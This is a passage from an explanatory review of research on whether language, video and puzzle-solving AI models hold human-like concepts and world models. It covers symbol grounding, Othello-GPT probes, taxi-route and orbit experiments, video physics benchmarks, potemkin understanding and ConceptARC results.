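The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked about the dimensions directly. In a third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation with people, at 0.76. The researchers estimate the human ceiling at about 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model is either fairly close to people or almost level with them.

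Here larger models did do better, mainly on sensory ratings. Gemma 3's correlation on sensory dimensions rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion. Ratings of how strongly a word relates to one's own movement didn't improve similarly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on them. Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models match people less well on sensory and motor features than on others. The newer results suggest that the sensory weakness shrinks in larger models but the motor weakness persists.

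Chlapanis and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to examine two smaller Gemma 3 models. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity across nouns correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched the human ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Forcing a feature to a high value made the model list more properties of the corresponding kind, an increase of 15 percentage points for a social feature and 5 for a sensory one. However, the features weren't specific to one dimension, and some also responded to unrelated words.

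The models therefore have much of the information that the first two experiments seemed to show they lacked, but they use it differently from people. For example, a model may give the same rating as a person when asked whether "funeral" relates to emotion, but leave emotion out when it lists associations for the word.

### Whether text can connect words to things

Even a model that listed exactly the right properties might only be linking words with other words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no other language trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more unknown signs, which he described as a merry-go-round, and none connects a sign to a real thing such as a horse or a tree. A person who already knows Chinese can interpret the signs, but only by using meaning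 that comes from that person and not from the dictionary.

Harnad aimed this objection at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensory representations, which he thought neural networks could supply. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived the objection for language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never encountered a coconut, so when it uses the word "coconut", the word seems to mean something only to the islanders.

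Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that the word "grounding" covers five relations. Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, sensorimotor grounding to sights and movements, relational grounding to other words, communicative grounding to a shared understanding between speakers, and epistemic grounding to a store of facts. They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four connect one representation with another, which doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about anything. Harnad's remedy has the same gap, since something still has to connect an image of a horse inside a system with horses.

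To say what referential grounding requires, they draw on philosophical theories of how brain states can have content. Two conditions recur in these theories:

1. A causal connection makes the internal state carry information about the thing, and the system uses the state because it does.
2. A history of selection or learning gives the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire until someone uses it as a sign of fire. Error is possible only when a signal has a function. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. When one of them fires with no edge present, it misrepresents the scene. Without that function, the firing would be a different pattern but not a mistake.

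A language model is causally connected to coconuts through the people who saw coconuts and wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can supply the function as well, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the ones they prefer. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), which discusses their argument, they also accept that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without such feedback. They don't claim that language models understand anything.

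The claim about function is the weakest part of this argument. Raters reward answers they believe, and some of those answers are false. If training selects a state because it leads to approval, the state's function may be to produce pleasing answers about coconuts, and a pleasing falsehood would then not be an error. Feedback from checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion would better support the claim that the state's function is to get the facts right.

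In a 2022 study that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, so learning from text had given it something close to the way colours are arranged, with red nearer to orange than to green. This counts against the idea that word statistics contain no information about the world. But an arrangement alone doesn't determine which colour is which, just as a map without place names could fit more than one island. The researchers supplied the first few matches between names and codes, and the codes were also text.

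If feelings and bodily experience are part of what an abstract word means, as some theories of grounded cognition hold, then the models in *The Grounding Gap*, which rarely mention them, have at best an incomplete grasp of "justice". If meaning depends on reference, two systems can refer to the same thing while associating it with different properties. The paper's correlation of 0.37 is therefore stronger evidence that models lack human-like concepts than that their words lack meaning. Even a high correlation wouldn't have refuted Harnad, because the octopus could learn from the islanders' messages that people associate funerals with grief.

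### Whether pictures help

If Harnad's remedy works, models trained on pictures should have more human-like word meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures are neither sufficient nor necessary for grounding. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model that learned to predict these recordings would connect words with sights and movements as richly as possible. Yet it would still be predicting data that people produced through their own contact with the world, much as a language model does. They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text, so the model might well perform better.

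The evidence on word meanings is thin and suggests that training with pictures has a limited benefit. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues in which visual training brought models closer to people for pairs of concrete words but did little for abstract ones. CLIP's text network, which was trained with pictures, had the highest typicality score on Rosch's smaller data set, but Word2Vec, which was trained without them, did better on the two larger ones.

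*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models, including versions of Qwen3 with and without vision. At 8 billion parameters, the version with vision scored lower on abstract words than the text-only version, with 0.27 against 0.37 in the first experiment and 0.22 against 0.32 in the second. Both scored 0.42 on concrete words. The versions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that pictures made the match worse. None of these studies tested the effect of training on video, which could matter most for movement, the dimension on which larger language models did not improve.

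## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of the world

People expect a street to stay where it is when another one closes. A driver who knows her city relies on this when she takes a detour. She may never have driven the new route, but she knows where she is and where each turn would take her. Someone who had only memorised a list of turns would be lost after the first diversion, even if every turn on the list was right.

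The driver has a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and rules that she can use to make predictions in new situations. Here the state is her location, and the rules specify where each turn leads. Language models and video generators are not directly trained to form such a representation, but having one might be the best way to predict well.

### A board the model never saw

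Othello is a game for two players on an 8×8 board. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the training data did not include the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours.

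After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, it misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights misclassified 25 per cent or more. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes do work if, instead of black and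 white, they are trained to identify the current player's discs and the opponent's, a distinction the first researchers hadn't thought to look for.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues altered the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one chosen square had changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The second result is more impressive because the model couldn't have seen such boards in training. Othello-GPT therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing the board, and it can apply the rules in new situations.

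The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples.

### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tried the same with something closer to everyday knowledge. They used records of taxi rides to build a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, then generated routes on it. Some routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest under simulated traffic, and some took random turns. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict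 the next direction.

By the usual measures, the models had learned the map. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

A model can predict legal moves without representing much about the game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

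Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. They took two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is possible after one must also be possible after the other. They let the model continue the first route 30 times and checked whether it gave each turn in those continuations a probability of at least 1 per cent after the second route. In the table, "same place, same continuations" is the score on this test. The last three columns show how often the model still reached its destination by a valid route when the researchers randomly replaced some of its turns with other legal ones.

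| Training routes | Intersection read correctly | Same place, same continuations | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The test of continuations is strict because a pair of routes fails if the model gives even one turn a low probability. If each continuation has 50 turns, the model has to pass 1,500 checks per pair. Even if it got only one turn in 2,000 wrong, with errors independent of each other, it would fail more than half the pairs. So the model trained on random routes could have a fairly accurate map despite scoring 50 per cent.

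Another test checked whether the models could tell different places apart. The model trained on random routes was almost perfect, and the other two did badly. The comparison is a little unfair to those two, because the test requires a model to accept every legal turn, and a model trained on shortest routes should treat most legal turns as unlikely. The test of continuations is fairer, because the shortest route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how one got there.

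Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each model's directions. They had each model generate 6,400 routes and wrote a program to fit that model's routes onto a single map. The program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a direction didn't match any street, it added a new one, choosing the street that let as much of the remaining route as possible fit the map. Even for the model trained on random routes, the resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross other streets.

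Random errors don't explain this. When the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the program produced a map much closer to the real one. But the map drawn from the model's routes may not depict anything inside the network, because a model that makes different mistakes on different routes may have no single map, and the program had to force the model's directions onto one.

Replacing 1 per cent of the turns with detours made the model trained on shortest routes fail almost a third of the time, although it had seemed the best navigator. The model trained on random routes had a flawed map, but it still coped when detours replaced half of its turns.

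The same contrast appeared in Othello. The model trained on random games passed the test of continuations 98 per cent of the time, and replacing some of its moves hardly affected it. A version trained on championship games scored 0 on the test, and replacing 10 per cent of its moves left only 5 per cent of its games valid. Good players reach few of the possible positions, just as shortest routes cover few of the ways through a city. This lack of variety is a plausible reason for the difference, because a model whose training data never shows anyone recovering from a mistake can predict that data without representing what would happen after one. The random data sets were also much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

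### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on other objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would make the same step. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

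Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model generalises from a few examples. A person who understands the state of a system should use it to learn new things about the system quickly. The simplest version has a counter on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. If the model learns that the first sequence has label 1, it should give the second the same label. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and calculate two scores:

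$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

Here $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the label that the model predicts for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary, because a model that always predicts 1 gives equal states the same label but never distinguishes different ones. On the five-position line, a transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored 0.48 and 0.68.

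For the orbits, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The transformer did poorly here too. After fine-tuning, it often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones.

The researchers then asked for the force itself. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, such as

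$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

and none resembled Newton's. A simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar known cases led to the correct law all five times.

The transformer didn't need to know the planets' masses to pass the test on our solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the mass. It only had to predict a force that points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. A list of positions contains almost no information about a planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. But the motion of two bodies of similar mass does reveal their masses, and when the researchers trained a model on such pairs, they again didn't get Newton's law.

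The strange formulas show only that the network's predictions don't follow a simple law. If predictions are bad enough, a search for the best formula will return an arbitrary one, and a search on a new sample will return another. Finding five formulas therefore doesn't show that the network contains five laws of gravity.

The study also sets a high standard. According to its appendix, the simulator computed the orbits from Kepler's equation, so a perfect predictor wouldn't have needed forces. Most people have never worked out a force law either, so a model's failure to find one is weak evidence that it lacks everyday human concepts. The poor score on the probe is more of a problem, because even a model in Kepler's style would need to track position and velocity.

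### What Othello models carry over to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, and the results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so training on the game hadn't raised either score.

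The researchers suggest that the models group boards by which moves are legal. Two boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same moves. The trained models were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

But training on the game did help with more natural tasks. The trained transformer identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. When the task was to identify which half of the board had more black discs, they were right 97 and 86 per cent of the time. The probe's random labels are unlike anything a player would want to know about a board. Othello-GPT seems to have much of the board available for new tasks, but in a form that favours what its training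 task required.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models trained to plan, for example by directing a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. Linear probes could read almost perfectly whether the next action was allowed. They read some facts about the situation well, such as whether the arm was empty, and others poorly.

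### Moving balls in generated videos

Video is the most obvious place to look for a model of the physical world. OpenAI called its 2024 report on the video generator Sora *Video generation models as world simulators*. *A Survey* (2025), which covers world models for robots, cites that report as a source of the idea. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a physical world model as a system that simulates the world "according to intrinsic physical laws", so producing realistic pictures is not enough to qualify.

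Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simulated videos whose physical laws they knew exactly. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 3 million of these videos. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video, which are enough to work out the speed, and had it generate the rest. Finally, they measured the balls' speed in the generated frames.

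For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was almost perfect, since measuring the original videos in the same way gave an error of 0.010. When the size and speed were outside that range, the model's error was 0.427. More data and larger models reliably reduced the error within the training range but not outside it.

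The model did better at recombining familiar things. The scenes in this test contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and hit one another. The researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When the model had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67 per cent of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. This fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data, but each added combination came with 100,000 more videos, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

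The models' errors in new conditions show how they generalise. In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it matched one of the two groups. When the gap between the groups was smaller, the model mostly got the medium speeds right. In another experiment, the training videos contained only fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it turn round, apparently because a video of a ball moving left was the closest match. A model that had learned that moving objects keep their speed and direction wouldn't do this.

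Kang and colleagues also tested which attributes determine what counts as a close match. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it frames showing a blue ball. Immediately after those frames, the model turned the ball into a blue square, and it did the equivalent in all 1,400 tests. Comparing the attributes in pairs gave a clear order of importance: colour, size, speed, then shape.

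This looks like the reverse of the strong shape bias that Jaini and colleagues found in image generators, but those generators had learned from captioned pictures of many kinds of object, while Kang and colleagues' models had seen only simple figures without names. A circle also covers 79 per cent of the square around it, so turning one into the other changes few pixels, while a new colour changes all of them. The order may therefore reflect how heavily the training objective penalises each change. Whatever the reason, people don't expect a ball to change shape because of its colour.

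Video doesn't always show the physical details that determine an outcome. Whether a ball fits through a gap, for example, can depend on a difference of less than a pixel, and in such cases the models produced plausible videos with the wrong outcome. No amount of training would fix this, because the frames don't contain the information needed to predict the outcome.

### Measuring physics in large video models

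Commercial video generators are trained on far more than moving balls, and their results look much better. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) claims that Google's Veo 3 can generate a basketball bouncing down stairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. If a model does well on cases that fall between its training examples, as in the experiments with missing speeds, then enough varied video could bring most everyday scenes within that range. We would expect a convincing basketball from a model that had learned mechanics, but also from one trained on many videos of basketballs.

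It is also hard to judge physics by eye. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video a point for each of five laws it respects, for example that objects don't float or pass through one another. This catches gross mistakes. *WorldBench* (2026) goes further by testing one physical concept at a time and estimating constants such as $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, from the generated video. An object that falls from rest covers a distance of

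$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2.$$

On Earth, a dropped ball falls about 1.2 metres in the first half second. If a ball in a generated video falls only 0.8 metres in that time, $g$ in the video is 6.4 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. A viewer might not notice, but a robot that had learned to catch from such videos would miss. *WorldBench* reports gaps in the leading models that differ from one concept to another.

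*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) uses measurement to evaluate eight video generators on 40 tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics and fluids. Each generator produced four videos per task, for a total of 1,280. Many earlier tests relied on another AI model to judge whether a video was physically correct, which is unreliable because such models have a limited grasp of physics themselves.

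*World Models*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that current video generators capture patterns that correlate with physics, such as objects usually falling, but don't enforce physical laws. When people imagine a falling ball, what they picture doesn't always obey those laws either, so occasional violations don't show that a model lacks human concepts. Failure in unfamiliar conditions where people succeed would be better evidence, and testing for it requires comparing models with human participants as well as with the laws of physics. The survey leaves open whether a system can learn how the world works by watching video or also has to act. Interactive puzzles test that question more directly.

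### Missing knowledge or the wrong test

A model may fail a test because it has no world model or because the test didn't elicit the one it has. A driver can know a city well and still give bad directions over the phone. To find out which, researchers can change something that should affect the result under only one explanation.

The test itself is unlikely to explain the failures in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The models had to continue a video, which is what they had trained to do, and there was no instruction to misunderstand. A model might still register the ball's speed correctly but produce a video with a more familiar speed. Researchers could check this by fitting a probe for speed on familiar videos and applying it to unfamiliar ones. If the probe recovered the right speed while the ball in the generated video moved at the wrong one, the model would have the information but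 not be using it. Kang and colleagues treat the models' internal knowledge as inaccessible, but the Othello experiments suggest that researchers can access some of it.

In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention forces. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the failure can't show that they lack it. It would be informative to give them the same numbers and say what they represent. If the predictions became accurate, the problem would have been recognising when to apply the law. That is still a shortcoming, because people also need to recognise a familiar concept when nobody names it.

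For the taxi routes, the difficulty of planning may have hidden part of what the models had learned. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with test routes that didn't require longer planning than the training routes, so that errors would more likely come from the model's map. Transformers with more layers did substantially better, while wider ones hardly improved. A network has to update the taxi's location after every turn, and more layers give it more steps in which to do so. This suggests that some of the original models did have poor maps, partly because of the network's design and not only because they were trained to predict the next turn.

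A network's design also affects what it learns from orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lemos and others, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the transformer's failure and investigates which built-in preferences would lead it to learn the force. The data alone may not favour the description that people prefer, as with size and colour in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

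Successes by the newest video generators can be as hard to interpret as failures. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues that Veo 3 can do many visual tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and that video models may become general tools for vision as language models did for text. But a language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it, and the paper acknowledges that the language model probably supplies the solution to some tasks. For example, if the task is to show which way a seesaw tips, the rewritten prompt may already include the answer. Testing the language model alone on the same tasks, and the video generator with the original prompts, would show which of the two solved them.

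## Defining a concept and applying it to new cases

The chatbots that predicted the force on a planet so poorly could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked. We usually expect people who state a rule correctly to be able to use it. If a pupil defines a haiku properly, her teacher will expect her to recognise one and, with some effort, to write one. Language models often give excellent definitions, so researchers have tested whether they can also use the concepts they define.

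### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by explaining why exams work for people. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it can reveal understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question about syllables exposes the mistake.

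In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

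A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. If people's only mistakes about haiku were getting the syllables wrong and thinking the lines must rhyme, two questions would be enough. But a model might get both points right and also count any poem that mentions cherry blossom as a haiku. It would pass the exam without having the concept, because its mistake isn't in $\mathcal{F}_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

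"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could apply concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from three domains: literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined 94.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. They then had to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table covers only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

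| Task | Wrong answers, average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify (guessing: 50%) | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The paper doubles the classification figures so that guessing scores 1, which is why its headline rate for that task is 0.55.

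A definition may be a poor keystone even for people, since students can recite definitions they don't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer exams that also required several correct classifications. The results improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would do that in only 35 per cent of cases.

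The tasks might also be too hard for people. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but human scores on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. Some of the labels are debatable too. Behavioural scientists decided which biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum, and a model that disagrees with them about a post may still understand the bias.

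The most convincing cases are those in which a model rejects its own work. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged the mistake. To measure this, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them, in a separate query, which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did so in only 2 per cent, but it got 39 per cent of the generation tasks wrong. It seems to have had stable misconceptions about some concepts, or standards that differed from the graders'.

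An automatic version of the test starts from exam questions that a model has answered correctly. The model writes related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. Its grades contradicted its own answers in 31 per cent of cases on average. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, but that assumes every contradiction comes from misunderstanding the concept. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong, which it could have done just by miscounting the generations.

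### Puzzles about inside, middle and same

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, leaves much less room for argument about the right answer than poems and biases do. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

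In a small puzzle of this kind, a row of five cells (blue, blue, grey, blue, blue) becomes a single grey cell, and a row of three (red, yellow, orange) becomes a single yellow cell. Most people would conclude that the rule is to keep the middle colour, so a row of green, grey and brown should become a single grey cell.

Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues built such puzzles around 16 concepts, including "centre", "inside and outside" and "same and different", in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 tests in all. They designed the puzzles to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91 per cent for people, 52 for the program that had won a public ARC competition, and 25 for GPT-4.

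Two years later, reasoning models had caught up with people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each grid written as rows of digits that stood for colours. o3 got up to 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for people at their first attempt.

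But the researchers also asked for the rule. They sorted the answers into rules that matched the intended concept, rules that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and rules that didn't fit. In a puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by number and take the second lowest, or the only one if there was just one. This works for the puzzle above, where grey is the rarest colour in the five-cell row, and yellow (4) comes between red (2) and orange (7). It also gives the right answer for a row of green (3), grey (5) and brown (9). But for a row of orange, red and yellow, the rule gives yellow, while the middle colour is red.

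The models also attempted the puzzles as pictures. The next table shows how often models that could run Python code produced the right grid and how often they stated the intended rule. For puzzles given as text, the share of intended rules combines the paper's separate figures for right and wrong grids.

| | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
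|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | at least 54% |

When given text, o3 produced many more correct grids than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. It did better because it used rules other than the intended one and applied rules more accurately. When given pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they misread the grid's size or misplaced objects. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

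The human figure is a minimum because nobody collected rules from people who got the grid wrong, so a fair comparison uses only correct grids. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did a similar share of Gemini's and 19 per cent of Claude's. The share for people was 7 per cent, or 9 per cent excluding rules too unclear to classify.

People saw pictures, though, and might also have used tricks with numbers if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this. Their data suggest that digits aren't the whole explanation, because when o3 worked from pictures, it still gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 30 per cent of its correct grids. It may have given some of those rules because it misread the picture.

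A stated rule might also not reflect how the model found its answer, but it is reasonable evidence, because in over 90 per cent of cases it described the grid that the model produced, right or wrong. The rules are less stable than the table suggests. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 tests, its rule stayed in the same class all three times on only about 55 per cent of the tests, so a model may find the intended rule in one run and use a substitute in another.

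### More tests of the same rule

A wrong rule can fit one test grid by luck but is less likely to fit ten. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with ten test grids. The best of the openly available language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

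In 70 per cent of the puzzles, the model solved some but not all of the ten grids. If it either had the rule or lacked it, and made no slips, it would have solved all ten or none. Substitute rules that cover only some cases would produce this pattern, but so would careless mistakes. Someone who knows the rule and draws 95 per cent of grids correctly would complete all ten only 60 per cent of the time. Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy varied so much between concepts, from 83 per cent of grids for "centre" to 36 for "same and different" and 33 for "count". The counting puzzles displayed the count in an unusual way, which may have made them harder.

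Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles. They checked whether the model's internal activity after reading the demonstrations was more similar for two puzzles of the same type than for two of different types, where chance is 50 per cent. At the layer with the clearest grouping, this was true in 73 per cent of comparisons when puzzles were grouped by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and in 64 per cent when they were grouped by concept. A person who was shown the puzzles and the 16 labels picked the intended concept 97 per cent of the time. The model's representations therefore partly reflect the human grouping, but they are organised more by operation than by concept. The researchers didn't change these representations to see whether the answers changed, so by Freiesleben's conditions they have shown coactivation but no functional role.

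Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the potemkin test to ARC and to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This isn't a direct repetition, since the concepts are puzzle rules rather than literary or economic terms. After seeing a puzzle's demonstrations, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- pick out the pairs of grids that follow it
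- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The three models named above produced the right grid on 84 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles. The five models in the study got both the grid and everything else right on 21 to 58 per cent of the public puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new ones.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task on 90 per cent of the puzzles, independently of the others, would pass all five on 59 per cent. Each task also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. To check the new puzzles, the researchers kept only those for which at least one of two or three colleagues had found the right grid, but they didn't test people on all five tasks. Models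 often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly, which is more telling than the drop itself. GPT-4o similarly rejected its own rhyme, but these models are about two years newer.

### Games without instructions

Scores on the original puzzles kept rising while researchers examined how models solve them. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released a harder set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 then solved 53 per cent of the original type of puzzle and 3 per cent of the new ones. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on the original type and 90.4 per cent on the new one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

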